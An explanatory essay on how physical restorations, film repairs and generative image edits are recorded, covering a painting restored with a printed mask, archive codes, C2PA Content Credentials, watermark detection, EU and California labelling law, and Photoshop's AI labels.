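Alex Kachkine, a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who restores paintings as a hobby, recorded one treatment in unusual detail. In *Physical restoration of a painting with a digitally-constructed mask*, published in *Nature*, Kachkine (2025) filled the losses in a late fifteenth-century oil painting with a printed film instead of a brush.

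The painting was sold in 2022 at an auction of the contents of a house in Brittany, and the auction house had no information about its painter or earlier owners. The supplement to Kachkine's preprint reconstructs its earlier treatments from physical evidence. Around 1800, someone probably transferred the paint from its original wooden boards to canvas, and around 1900 someone moved it to the boards it is on now. A fairly skilled restorer retouched the blue robe in oil and gave the central figure's face a warmer skin tone, possibly to please an owner. Later somebody filled the infant's damaged face in watercolour and left the rest unfinished.

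No written record of any of these treatments came with the painting, so the supplement presents the sequence as a hypothesis. For example, the woven texture suggests that the painting spent a period on canvas, but it could also have come from a canvas laid against the surface in storage.

Before cleaning the painting, Kachkine photographed it with its stains, yellowed varnish and smears of epoxy glue. Those photographs are now the main evidence of the old watercolour on the infant, because the cleaning washed it off.

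The supplement lists the materials, as the code requires. Kachkine tested isopropanol, methanol, white spirit and acetone on small spots, undiluted and at three dilutions, and watched the paint through a digital microscope. Isopropanol diluted by half removed the top varnish, water removed the watercolour, and white spirit removed the older varnish beneath. Kachkine left some of the oil retouching and epoxy in place because removing them might have damaged original paint.

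The next step was to map the damage. In the map accompanying MIT News' *Have a damaged painting?*, green lines mark splits in the wood, thin red lines mark cracks in the paint, blue areas mark large losses, and pink areas mark small defects such as scratches. Such a map gives the reason for each repair as well as its location, which is more than the black-and-white mask behind a generative fill records.

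Kachkine then scanned the cleaned painting at high resolution and, according to Hatfield (2025), in *Mechanical engineer develops AI-generated digital masks to restore damaged paintings*, reconstructed the missing areas with off-the-shelf generative AI programs. Kachkine instead copied the infant's face from *The Presentation in the Temple* in Washington, by the unidentified painter known as the Master of the Prado Adoration, to whom Kachkine also attributes the damaged panel.

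The finished film uses 57,314 colours to fill 5,612 losses, which cover 66,205 square millimetres, about 22% of the painting. A layer of white ink lies under the coloured ink, and a removable varnish separates the film from the paint.

Applying the film took 3.5 hours. MIT News describes this as the entire process, but according to the supplement it covers only the application, not the cleaning. Kachkine estimates that the method is 66 times faster than retouching by hand, based on a calculated 232 hours of manual work (101 mixing colours and 131 painting). The figure of 66 is a rough guess, because the supplement's estimates for the manual work range from 2 hours to almost 11,000 under other assumptions.

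### What the mask file records

A conservator who retouches by hand can't describe thousands of spots and normally marks areas on a photograph instead. The mask file records every spot, with about 37 million filled pixels at 600 per inch. Kachkine told MIT News that a conservator working on the painting in 100 years would know very clearly what had happened to it, and that this had never been possible before.

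The file is also easy to check, because the fill it describes is a separate object. A conservator can compare the file with the film on the painting, or take the film off. Kachkine left a prototype on the painting for two months in a stable room, then peeled it off nearly in one piece, using isopropanol where it stuck. Nobody knows how the film will behave after a century of handling. According to Scimex's *Removable mask could be used for fast restoration of oil paintings*, the method so far works only on varnished paintings with a smooth surface.

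The mask file doesn't record all of the repairs, although Kachkine's supplement calls the mask "a complete record of loss compensation". The file can't include the grey watercolour that Kachkine applied by hand where the white ink showed through, and it also leaves out the old oil retouching and epoxy that survived the cleaning. A conservator needs the written account to learn about these repairs. The published paper gives 5,612 losses and the supplement gives 5,712, perhaps because Kachkine revised the count between versions.

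The file shows which colours Kachkine added but not where they came from, which could matter for the infant's face. Kachkine attributed the panel to a painter based on its size, style and recurring motifs, without dating the wood or analysing the pigments, and stressed that the attribution served only to find similar paintings to borrow from. The infant's restored face comes from a work by that painter. Someone who had seen only a photograph of the restored panel could take the face as further evidence for the attribution, which would be circular. Anyone who examines the panel itself is unlikely to make this mistake, since Hatfield reports that the restored areas are clearly distinguishable.

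Some conservators would rather fill less. Smithsonian Magazine's *Graduate Student Develops an AI-Based Approach to Restore Time-Damaged Artwork* quotes the chemist Hartmut Kutzke, who suggests that a conservator might fix loose paint back in its original place instead of retouching. It adds that some institutions now restore a work only on a screen and show the result beside the untouched original. Factum Foundation's *An innovative intervention on a panel painting by Antoni Peris* describes a middle course the foundation took with a panel at the Prado. The foundation adapted a scan of another panel, in Valencia, printed the new surface in relief, cast it as a flexible skin, and tested the skin on a replica of the Prado's panel.

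Restoring only a scan leaves the original object untouched, but it doesn't make the new content accurate. *A coarse-to-fine restoration framework integrating deep semantic inpainting and texture-aware refinement* presents AI restorations of Chinese landscape paintings as an aid to viewing, not a replacement for the originals. The paper treats a high "average gradient" as proof that the method preserves historical information. Average gradient measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, so invented brushstrokes can raise it as easily as real ones.

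The closest digital equivalent to Kachkine's film is an image file with layers. Photoshop puts a generative fill on a separate layer, and hiding that layer brings back the original pixels. But saving the picture as a JPEG for the public merges the layers, so only the editor, who has the layered file, can undo the fill.

### Finding retouching without the record

Under an ultraviolet lamp, old natural-resin varnish glows a hazy green, while fresh retouching on top of it absorbs the light and appears as a dark patch. The Los Angeles County Museum of Art (LACMA) has a standard workflow for photographing both the visible glow and the ultraviolet light reflected from the surface. A conservator can lay such a photograph over the treatment record to check whether the dark patches match the recorded fills.

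Ultraviolet light reveals retouching only if the retouching and its surroundings respond differently to the lamp. Retouching under the varnish may not show, because the varnish's own glow hides it. Some varnishes also contain substances that absorb ultraviolet and conceal everything beneath them. The medium in old retouching can start to glow as it ages, which reduces the contrast. An ultraviolet photograph that shows no retouching therefore doesn't prove that the painting has none. Some original pigments also look dark under the lamp, as do places where someone has cleaned off the varnish, and both can be mistaken for retouching.

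Conservators can also use low-angle light to see changes in surface texture, and a microscope to see whether new paint runs across old cracks. On an X-ray, a filled loss often stands out because it lacks the lead white used in many old paintings. If a cross-section of a tiny paint sample has a layer of dirt between two layers of colour, someone applied the upper one much later. The American code allows such samples only with the owner's consent.

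Retouching can also become easier to see with time. *A Silver Monochrome "Concetto spaziale" by Lucio Fontana* reports that earlier retouching was visible in two corners of the painting because it had altered. Digital pixels don't age, so a generative fill will never become visible this way. Its traces stay the same unless re-saving the file removes them, although detectors may get better at finding them.

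Even when an examiner finds a change, she may not know who made it. A 1979 X-ray showed a large Cupid under the bare wall in Vermeer's *Girl Reading a Letter at an Open Window*, in Dresden. Scholars generally assumed that Vermeer had painted it out himself as an artistic choice. Almost forty years later, laboratory tests found old varnish and dirt between the Cupid and the paint on top, so someone else had covered it long after Vermeer finished the picture. The museum has since uncovered the Cupid. A treatment record would have prevented the misinterpretation.

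*Blue or gold?* describes a similar discovery in a Crucifixion from about 1425, held by a museum in Utrecht. In 2020 a conservator found that the blue background behind its figures was later paint over a fully gilded surface. The museum then had to decide whether to keep the blue as part of the object's history or return to the gold. A digital reconstruction shows the gilded version without altering the panel.

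The Dresden, Utrecht and Brittany paintings all had major changes with no usable record of who made them. A missing treatment report is therefore no evidence that an old painting was never treated. It is better evidence when the work is recent and has always been in one museum with consistent records. Similarly, a missing label is no evidence that a photograph was never edited, unless the checker knows every program that has handled the file.

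### Repairs to film

Film archives can keep the damaged original more easily, because they repair a copy. *A Classical Approach to Authentically Restoring Film* gives the example of wet-gate printing, in which a technician runs the scratched film through a liquid while copying it. The liquid fills the scratches so that they no longer scatter light. The process adds no invented imagery to the copy, and the original remains available for comparison.

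A film's original is harder to identify. The Österreichisches Filmmuseum's *Digital Film Restoration Policy* states that there is "no such thing as a single original" in motion pictures. A film may survive as a camera negative, several intermediate copies and many prints, some with different cuts, and a frame missing from one print may exist in another. The record of a restoration therefore has to identify the reels the restorer scanned.

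The International Federation of Film Archives (FIAF) adopted a code in 1998 and replaced it in 2025. Under the old code, FIAF (1998), archives were to complete only what was incomplete, document fully the technical and aesthetic choices they made when copying, and keep the source material afterward. The code went further on access than the American conservators' code, since archives had to explain any debatable decision to "any audience or researcher". The FIAF statutes require member archives to sign the code and agree to be bound by it.

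Other guidance also calls for documentation. Bowser (1990), in *Some Principles of Film Restoration*, tells restorers to log their method, indicate unavoidable changes and do nothing that a successor can't undo. She also warns against letting a revision become the standard version. The Association of Moving Image Archivists (AMIA, 2025), in a code revised in July 2025, asks members to document restoration decisions and to avoid altering original materials whenever possible. The International Council of Museums (ICOM, 2026) adopted a new code in June 2026 that, according to CIMAM's *ICOM adopts its revised Code of Ethics for Museums*, makes museums responsible for documenting, conserving and restoring their collections.

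Bowser's warning matters more now that digital tools make it easy to remove every sign of age. In an article for the UCLA Film & Television Archive, a critic of over-restoration reports a proposal to make two versions of each film, an archival one for long-term preservation and a "popular" one for the market. People could check the popular version against the archival one, provided the archive lets them see it.

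### Logs of digital repair

After scanning a film, a restorer can replace damaged pixels in several ways, and each needs a different entry in the log.

| Repair | Source of the new pixels | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dust | The frame before or after | The mask and the number of the source frame |
| Rebuilding a missing frame | A calculation from the frames on either side | The frame number and the method |
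| Replacing a scene from another print | A second copy of the film | The identity of that copy |
| Extending or inventing a picture | A generative model | The mask and the generated pixels |

Neighbouring frames are a reliable source for a still background, whose pixels Qi and colleagues call recoverable, but they are less reliable for anything that moves. At 24 frames per second, a hand that crosses a picture 4,096 pixels wide in two seconds moves about 85 pixels between frames. A program that rebuilds a missing frame puts the hand halfway between its known positions, which is a good guess only if the hand moved steadily.

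The archive has to keep the pixels of a generated fill. Logging only the model and the prompt is not enough, because the same model and prompt produce a different fill from another random starting point.

With the right files, anyone can test whether the log is complete. Suppose the archive keeps the scan $x$, the mask $M$ and the repaired pixels $f$ for each frame. The frame that these files predict is

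$$y' = Mf + (1-M)\,x$$

which is the same formula as for a spliced fill. If the published frame $y$ equals $y'$ at every pixel, the log accounts for every change since the scan. If 400 pixels differ in one corner, somebody changed that corner without recording it. The comparison needs an uncompressed master, because compression alters pixels everywhere. The log also has to include any colour correction, so that the checker can apply it to $y'$ before comparing.

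Most of the cost of such a record comes from storing the scan. At 4,096 by 3,112 pixels and four bytes per pixel, a frame takes up about 51 megabytes, and a 90-minute film at 24 frames per second takes up 6.6 terabytes. A mask that marks the repaired pixels, using one bit per pixel, adds 3% before compression. If the repairs changed one pixel in a thousand, the new pixels would add less than 7 gigabytes. An archive that already keeps its scans could log every repaired pixel for very little extra money.

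This test assumes that the stored scan is genuine. With film, a doubtful archivist can scan the reel again. A digital photograph has no reel behind it, so the earliest surviving file has to serve as the original, and a checker must have some other reason to trust that file. (Some signed metadata can store an earlier version of the picture, but someone still has to trust whoever stored it.)

AI additions to a film are easier to check when the original survives. For the version of *The Wizard of Oz* that opened in 2025 at the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue with a giant curved screen, technicians used generative AI to extend the 1939 images far beyond their original edges. Because the old film survives, anybody with a copy can see where the new areas begin. In the same year, the company Fable announced a plan to recreate the 43 minutes that the studio RKO cut from Orson Welles's *The Magnificent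 Ambersons* in 1942. That footage is lost. Documents about the missing scenes could help to check the story and staging, but not the individual frames.

### Generated footage in documentaries

Film restorers start with real footage, but documentary makers can now generate historical footage from nothing. Stephanie Jenkins, an archival producer, found producers already doing this with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*. Archival producers, who find and verify old material for documentaries, founded the Alliance to share knowledge and influence their industry. The founders explain in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance develops guidelines for AI use in documentaries* that they were particularly worried about photorealistic images presented as primary sources.

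Documentaries reuse one another's footage, so a false shot can spread far beyond the film it came from. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) quotes an open letter from the Alliance, with over 100 signatures, which warns that such material could end up "forever muddying the historical record". When another producer copies a clip, the disclosure in the first film's closing credits is not copied with it.

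The Archival Producers Alliance's guidelines recommend a cue sheet, a list of every generated element with details such as the software used. The Alliance's template, the *APA GenAI Tracker / Cue Sheet*, serves legal and other purposes. Rachel Antell, a co-director of the Alliance, told Nieman Lab that productions already keep such sheets for music and archive footage but treat generated elements "as though they have no provenance". The Alliance says that without this information, lawyers may hold up a film or a distributor may drop it. It has sent the guidelines to Netflix, Amazon, Apple and other large streaming services.

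Music cue sheets work partly because composers' royalties depend on them, so someone outside the production notices an omission. Nobody is waiting for royalties from a generated crowd scene. Lawyers and distributors have some reason to ask for the new sheet, but they see only what the producer enters, and viewers normally don't see it at all.

Someone who consents to having their voice recreated can independently confirm how it was done. In Squire (2025), in *Tool Kit*, the filmmaker Watson describes using an ElevenLabs program to recreate the voice that Jaime, a participant in the documentary, had before a gender transition. The program learned the voice from old clips and later took its inflections from a new recording by Jaime, who stayed involved throughout. Jaime can confirm or deny Watson's account, but nobody can do the same for an invented street scene from 1910.

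### Honest records and dishonest editors

Conservators' rules have few means of enforcement. The American code provides for written complaints and possible disciplinary action, but not for routine inspection of treatment records. In a 1993 discussion on the Conservation DistList, an email list for conservators, one participant responded to a claim that the code had no effective enforcement by recalling a complaint against a regional conservation centre that had led to a review and a change in the centre's practice. The participant still thought the institute lacked the authority to regulate its members' work. This complaint shows that the procedure can work, but a single case is little evidence of how complete most records are.

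This record-keeping works mainly because museum conservators usually gain nothing by hiding a fill. A colleague may have to remove it one day and will need to know what it is made of, and the conservator who made it will often treat the object again and use the old notes.

People do hide changes when money or reputation is at stake. The repainted face in the Brittany panel may have been a favour to an owner. *Steps In Preserving The Artifact* mentions private collectors who cut the main titles out of films to hide that they had obtained the prints illegally. A dealer can ask more for a painting that appears undamaged, and the American code tells conservators to watch for conflicts of interest when they take part in authentication, appraisal or art dealing. Conservation records are least reliable when someone has a motive to hide changes, as a person who publishes a deceptive photograph does.

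Someone who wants to deceive can ignore the conservators' rules, discard the original, choose a tool that leaves few traces, and attach a false label or none. Better record-keeping would not help a checker who has only the finished picture. But a news agency or film archive can adopt most of these rules immediately. It can keep the first file from the camera, save each fill and its mask separately, and let an outsider rebuild the published version.

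## What a label records and what its signature proves

Content Credentials add to a published picture some of the information a careful archive would keep in its files. A checker can test the signature in seconds, but the signature covers an account that the editing software wrote, and the standard makes much of that account optional.

### One edited photograph

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the specification, describes a photograph from which someone removed a tree using an imaginary program called ExampleGenAI Studio. The record starts with a list of actions, in which `c2pa.opened` shows that the program opened an existing file at 10:00:00 on 1 April 2025 and `c2pa.edited` shows an edit 90 seconds later. The program itself supplies these times. Every record has to begin with either `c2pa.opened` or `c2pa.created`,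 which is for new pictures.

The `c2pa.edited` entry also has a source type, a code from a vocabulary of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Four codes matter for fills:

| Source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model made the whole picture, with no existing picture as its main input |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the picture |
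| `compositeSynthetic` | The picture combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the change |

The tree picture has the second code in the table. A photograph in which a model had only reduced the noise would have the same code, so the code alone doesn't show whether the content changed. C2PA's guide also uses the codes inconsistently. In another of its examples, a program enhances an existing picture with a generative model, and the entry has the code `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. Software that showed viewers only this code would present an enhanced photograph as entirely artificial.

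The `c2pa.opened` entry points to a description of the earlier file, which the standard calls a parent ingredient. If the earlier file had Content Credentials, the description can link to them, so a checker can follow the history back one file at a time. If it had none, checking software reports "unknown provenance" for the parent but still accepts the new record as valid.

The last two parts are the hash and the signature. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. In simplified form, the software calculates

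$$b = H(\text{file}), \qquad c = \left(H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)\right), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(c)$$

where $b$ is the hash of the file without the record. The statements $a_1$ to $a_n$ are called assertions, and one of them contains $b$ while another contains the list of actions. The claim $c$ holds the hashes of all the assertions, and the software calculates the signature $s$ from the claim with the signer's private key $k$.

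If a forger changes one pixel, the file no longer matches $b$. If she writes the correct new value of $b$ into its assertion, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If she corrects the claim too, the signature is no longer valid, and she needs $k$ to make a new one. Deleting the `c2pa.edited` entry fails for the same reason. Software can check all this with only the public half of the key, which comes with the record in an X.509 certificate. Websites also use this long-established format, which is one of several existing standards on which C2PA (2025) says it based the design.

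### Recording the region

The standard lets a tool record where it made a change. In the tree example, the `c2pa.edited` entry has a field called `changes`, which gives a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high and a note that the area used to contain a tree. A tool can also use a circle or a polygon, and for video it can add a time range. C2PA recommends filling in the field when an action affected only part of a picture and the tool has precise data. It doesn't require this because some editors don't work with defined regions, so a record without the field is still valid.

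Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.4* documents a free code library that supports these regions, so developers don't have to write that part from scratch. Each developer still decides whether to record the regions, and an editing tool built with the library can leave the field empty.

Even an accurate region may be rough. If the tree filled 60% of its rectangle, the rectangle would have a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75 against the true mask. In C2PA's video example, a single rectangle marks a face replacement from second 32.5 to second 47, which is 348 frames at 24 frames per second. The speaker probably moves during that time.

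Pixel coordinates can also become wrong when an image is resized. If someone halves the size of the tree picture and signs the result, the rectangle in the older record still starts 320 pixels from the left edge, but the area it was meant to mark now starts at 160. C2PA therefore advises giving positions as percentages when a file may change size.

None of this shows whether the tool also redrew the pixels outside the rectangle. A checker who has the parent file can find out by subtracting one picture from the other. She can confirm that a file is the parent by comparing its hash with the one in the parent's own credentials, if it had any. The hash in the `c2pa.opened` entry can't confirm this because it covers the description of the parent, not the picture.

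### Whether the record is genuine

A valid signature shows that the record was signed with a particular key and belongs to this file. The table shows what happens when someone tries to bypass the signature.

| What somebody does | What checking software finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one pixel, or re-saves the file in a program that ignores credentials | The file doesn't match its record |
| Deletes the record | No record |
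| Deletes the record and signs a new one with her own certificate | A valid signature from an unfamiliar signer |
| Opens an unlabelled AI picture in a well-known editor and exports it | A valid signature from a familiar signer, and a parent of unknown origin |
| Steals a well-known signer's key, or tricks that signer's device | A valid signature from a familiar signer |

A mismatch between an image and its signed label is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary compression also causes one. An unfamiliar signer is a problem only for people who don't look at the name, and verification software can warn them by comparing the certificate with a list of accepted issuers.

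The case in the last row has already occurred. In September 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III camera to get a valid signature on a picture that the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation also removes the guarantee from every genuine photograph with the same kind of certificate. An independent timestamp can show that a signature is older than the revocation, but in a case like Nikon's the flaw was there from the start, so an early date would prove little.

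### Whether the list of edits is true and complete

Under C2PA's guiding principles, *Content Credentials* does not rate a record as "good" or "bad". Validation checks only whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. A record can therefore pass even if it omits an edit or contains a false statement.

A record can include statements that the signer gathered from elsewhere, which the standard separates from assertions the signer created. *Writing assertions and actions*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer documentation, gives an example in which a capture time and camera model (a Canon EOS R5) are flagged as not created by the signer. If an editing program copied those details from the file's ordinary metadata, its signature shows only that they haven't changed since signing.

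A truthful record can also be incomplete. Suppose a photographer removes a bystander in a program that writes no credentials, then crops the result in one that does. The final file has a valid record that lists the crop but not the removal. The only clue is that the parent image has unknown provenance, which would also be true of an old, untouched photograph. The standard also allows software to prune or summarise part of a picture's history, and a summary can replace a chain of records with a single source type that the signer declares.

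The C2PA standard lets a tool store the prompt, the mask, the reference images and settings such as the random seed, which fixes the starting noise. This optional record may be the most useful part of the standard for a checker who doesn't trust the signer. With the record, the original photograph and the same version of the model, the checker could run the fill again. Since the fill depends on the seed, a close match would be strong evidence that the record is true. The match might not be exact, because different graphics processors can round numbers differently, and with a commercial model often only the company could run the test. C2PA also warns that prompts can contain personal information, which gives developers a reason not to store them.

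A true record can also mislead. Someone who wants people to dismiss a genuine photograph of a police beating could use generative fill on a patch of sky. The record would correctly list an AI edit, but unless it identified the edited area, viewers couldn't tell that the people in the picture were untouched.

### Unsigned IPTC fields

The same source-type codes can also sit unsigned in a picture's IPTC metadata, where anyone with a free metadata editor can add, change or delete them. A code for generative fill is still some evidence of a fill, since few people mark genuine photographs as AI-edited. The code for an ordinary camera photograph is almost no evidence that a picture is genuine, because a forger can add it just as easily.

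Signing the file later makes the field only slightly more reliable. The hash normally covers ordinary metadata, so changing the code after signing causes a mismatch, but signing doesn't correct a code that was already false.

### What a missing record means

Anyone can strip embedded metadata from a file, deliberately or by taking a screenshot. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's remedy, durable Content Credentials. These back up the hash in the file with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, which software can use to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

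Using a watermark to look up a lost record helps against accidental loss, but the recovered record describes the picture as it was at signing. A watermark that survives compression may also survive a small fill, so the lookup could return a genuine record for a photograph that somebody has since altered. The hash won't match, but that doesn't prove the picture was altered, because compression alone also breaks the match.

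In the newsroom example, a missing label establishes little. Of 100,000 photographs, 2,000 contain a fill. If half the fills come from tools that write a label, and half of those labels survive until publication, 500 published fills have a label and 1,500 do not. The chance that an unlabelled photograph contains a fill drops only from 2% to about 1.5%. If nine in ten fills came from such tools and nine in ten labels survived, 380 fills would still be unlabelled, and the chance would be about 0.4%.

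Josh Becker, the state senator behind a 2026 revision of California's labelling law, raised the same concern in a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1000* (2026). He argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not there is reason to think so.

### Watermarks on partial edits

A watermark is in the pixels, so it survives the removal of metadata. The Intercept's reporters tried to check the White House arrest photograph for SynthID, Google's watermark. SynthID has covered some partial edits since February 2025, when Google Photos began adding it to pictures edited with its Reimagine feature. A positive result is evidence that a Google tool made or edited the picture, but it doesn't show what was changed or where. According to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine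 in Magic Editor* (2025), some edits may be too small to label and detect, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background.

Google's announcement doesn't describe how the mark spreads over an edited picture, but a simplified model shows why size matters. Suppose that a tool marks only the pixels it fills, that the hidden pattern has a correlation of 0.02 with those pixels, and that the picture has a million pixels. As with the sensor noise fingerprint, chance variation in the measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels. If the detector may raise a false alarm on 1 unmarked picture in 1,000, it would find this share of the marks:

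| Share of the picture filled | Testing the whole picture | Testing only the filled area |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 14% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% |

A record that gives the region would therefore make the watermark much easier to check, and the watermark would support the record. These percentages follow from the assumed correlation and aren't measurements of SynthID. Without a record, testing every possible region would also find more marks, but with many more chances for a false alarm.

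Forged marks are a separate risk. Becker's statement lists spoofing among the weaknesses of current marking methods, along with compression and added noise. Someone could make a genuine photograph look artificial by adding an AI watermark to it, and a detector would correctly report that the watermark was present.

### Marks in the original

A camera or publisher can also watermark the whole original, so that later edits show up as gaps in the mark. This resembles the sensor test, except that the mark can be stronger than sensor noise and nobody needs the camera to check it.

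A mark with a correlation of 0.2 would give a 32 by 32 block the error rates that the sensor test needed 128 by 128 blocks to reach in the earlier example. A photograph of four million pixels has about 3,900 of the smaller blocks, so at a failure rate of 0.05%, about two would fail by chance in each untouched photograph on average. If the checker required two neighbouring blocks to fail, a false alarm would occur in about one untouched photograph in 600, but she would miss some fills that fit inside one block.

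Unlike a missing label, an intact mark is evidence that nobody has filled a picture since the publisher marked it. Of all the labels described here, it comes closest to showing that a picture contains no generative fill. However, somebody could have edited the picture before it was marked. As with the sensor test, a forger who learns the pattern can add it to her fill, and full regeneration or AI upscaling may erase it from the whole picture.

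### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name, to mark generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the British law firm Lewis Silkin.

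Providers don't have to mark an edited photograph when the AI only assists with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Examples include removing dust spots and red-eye, reducing noise, blurring faces and "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation". Edits that need a mark include removing, replacing or inserting people or objects in a way that changes the meaning, substantially modifying a face, and altering someone's skin colour. The altered White House arrest photograph, with its added tears and darker skin, would probably need a mark on both of the last two grounds.

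The guidelines require less information than Content Credentials can hold. Providers need not keep a full history of a file, and a detection tool must show whether AI generated or manipulated the content but need not show where. Platforms are only encouraged to preserve the marks. Article 50(4) separately requires professional users of AI to tell viewers when content is a deepfake, meaning a realistic false depiction of people, places or events.

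A provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, but Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026).

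### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the state soon rewrote much of it in SB 1000, which has been in force since 30 September 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the new version in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, whereas the old version applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

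Providers have to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. It gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It doesn't have to identify the altered region. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their own disclosures, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

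The exemption covers a "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing or changing colour. The June version of the bill also listed changes to brightness and contrast, sharpening, file conversion and noise removal. None of these involves filling an area with new content.

Duties for large platforms begin later, on 1 January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices on 1 January 2028. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosure has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, but has no duty to look for such cases. A violation can cost $5,000 for each day it continues.

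### Three edits under both laws

Neither law names all three of the edits below, so some of the entries are interpretations.

| Edit with a generative tool | EU, Article 50(2) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a skin blemish | Probably exempt | Probably needs a hidden disclosure |
| Removing a person | Needs a mark if the removal changes the meaning | Needs a hidden disclosure |
| Extending the background | Exempt if it only adapts the format | Probably needs a hidden disclosure |

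Removing a blemish resembles the dust-spot and red-eye corrections in the EU guidelines, though smoothing a whole face could count as substantial facial modification. California law appears to require a disclosure for the blemish edit. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which may be hard to achieve because metadata is easy to remove and a watermark may not work on so few pixels. A provider could argue that marking such an edit isn't technically feasible.

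Whether the EU rule requires a mark when a person is removed depends on the meaning of the picture. Taking a stranger out of a beach snapshot may change nothing important, but taking a witness out of a photograph of an accident does. The software fills a person-shaped hole in both cases and can't easily tell them apart. A cautious provider would mark every removal. A provider that marks only the removals it considers significant will sometimes omit a mark that a news agency would want.

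An exempt fill can be large. Extending a picture's background to take it from 4:3 to 16:9 at the same height makes it a third wider, so a quarter of the finished frame comes from the model. The guidelines exempt pixel filling for this purpose, even though they also say that standard editing doesn't generate new content. The exemption would presumably not apply if the new quarter contained a crowd that wasn't there.

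For colour changes, however, the EU is stricter than California. Darkening a person's skin requires a mark in the EU, but in California it could count as a minor modification if the exemption for colour changes is read literally.

Both laws also apply only to certain kinds of software. An editor who removes the accident witness with an old patch-copying program produces the same false picture. California's law doesn't cover that program because it isn't generative AI, and Article 50(2) probably doesn't either if the program only follows fixed rules. Someone can therefore be removed from a photograph without a label being added, even when every company involved has obeyed the law.

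## Labels observed in use

In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and later updates) on assignments for the paper. Editors warned in an email that the software's AI features work "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can lead to metadata that identifies a photograph as AI-generated. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the email and reprints part of a report by the technology site The Verge.

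According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, the email named no feature, and nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that Photoshop altered or mislabelled. The rule was a precaution, but photographers had reason to take it seriously. In May, Harrison Dupré of Futurism reported that the newspaper had reminded freelancers not to submit anything that generative AI had "generated, modified or enhanced". A label in the file would suggest a breach of that rule even if the tool had only removed a speck of dust.

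The newspaper doesn't object to provenance records themselves. It was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, and in 2021 its researchers built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication.

### What triggers Photoshop's label

According to an Adobe help page, the company's apps attach C2PA metadata whenever someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool. Users can't switch this off, and AI features that Adobe calls traditional don't trigger it. The metadata may include the app, the model, the time of use, a unique identifier, and whether the model made the whole picture or modified an existing one. California's law requires nearly the same details. Adobe's list doesn't include which part of the picture was edited, so the metadata for removing a speck and for removing a person might differ only in the time and the identifier.

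Januschewsky (2026), in *Photoshop 2027*, a German-language guide for Adobe users, found no complete list on Adobe's site of the tools that trigger the label, and could not confirm whether Relight, a new tool that adds virtual lamps to a picture, does. The Verge reported that automated selection tools may now count as AI features. Selecting an area adds no pixels, so by Adobe's description it should not trigger a label, but neither source tested this.

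CAPA Canada, a photographers' association, sorts Photoshop's tools in its *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025) by whether they add Content Credentials. The list predates Adobe's automatic labels, but it matches Adobe's current rule.

| Edit in Photoshop | Label, according to CAPA Canada |
|---|---|
| Removing something with the Clone Stamp or the Spot Healing Brush | No |
| Removing something with the Remove tool, generative AI off | No |
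| Replacing the sky with one from another photograph | No |
| Reducing noise | No |
| Adding or removing anything with Generative Fill | Yes |
| Extending the picture with Generative Expand | Yes |

A photographer can replace an entire sky without getting a label, but gets one for removing a speck of dust with Generative Fill. Tools that trigger a label and tools that don't can produce results that look the same.

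Photoshop's Remove tool may or may not use generative AI. PetaPixel's *Photoshop Now Automatically Removes All Those Pesky Distractions* (2024) reports that an update let the tool use Adobe's Firefly model, and that the tool automatically selects a technology to suit the situation. Brinsa describes three modes, with generative AI on, off, or set to Auto. In Auto, a photographer who removes a drinks can from a pavement doesn't choose whether a model generates the new paving stones.

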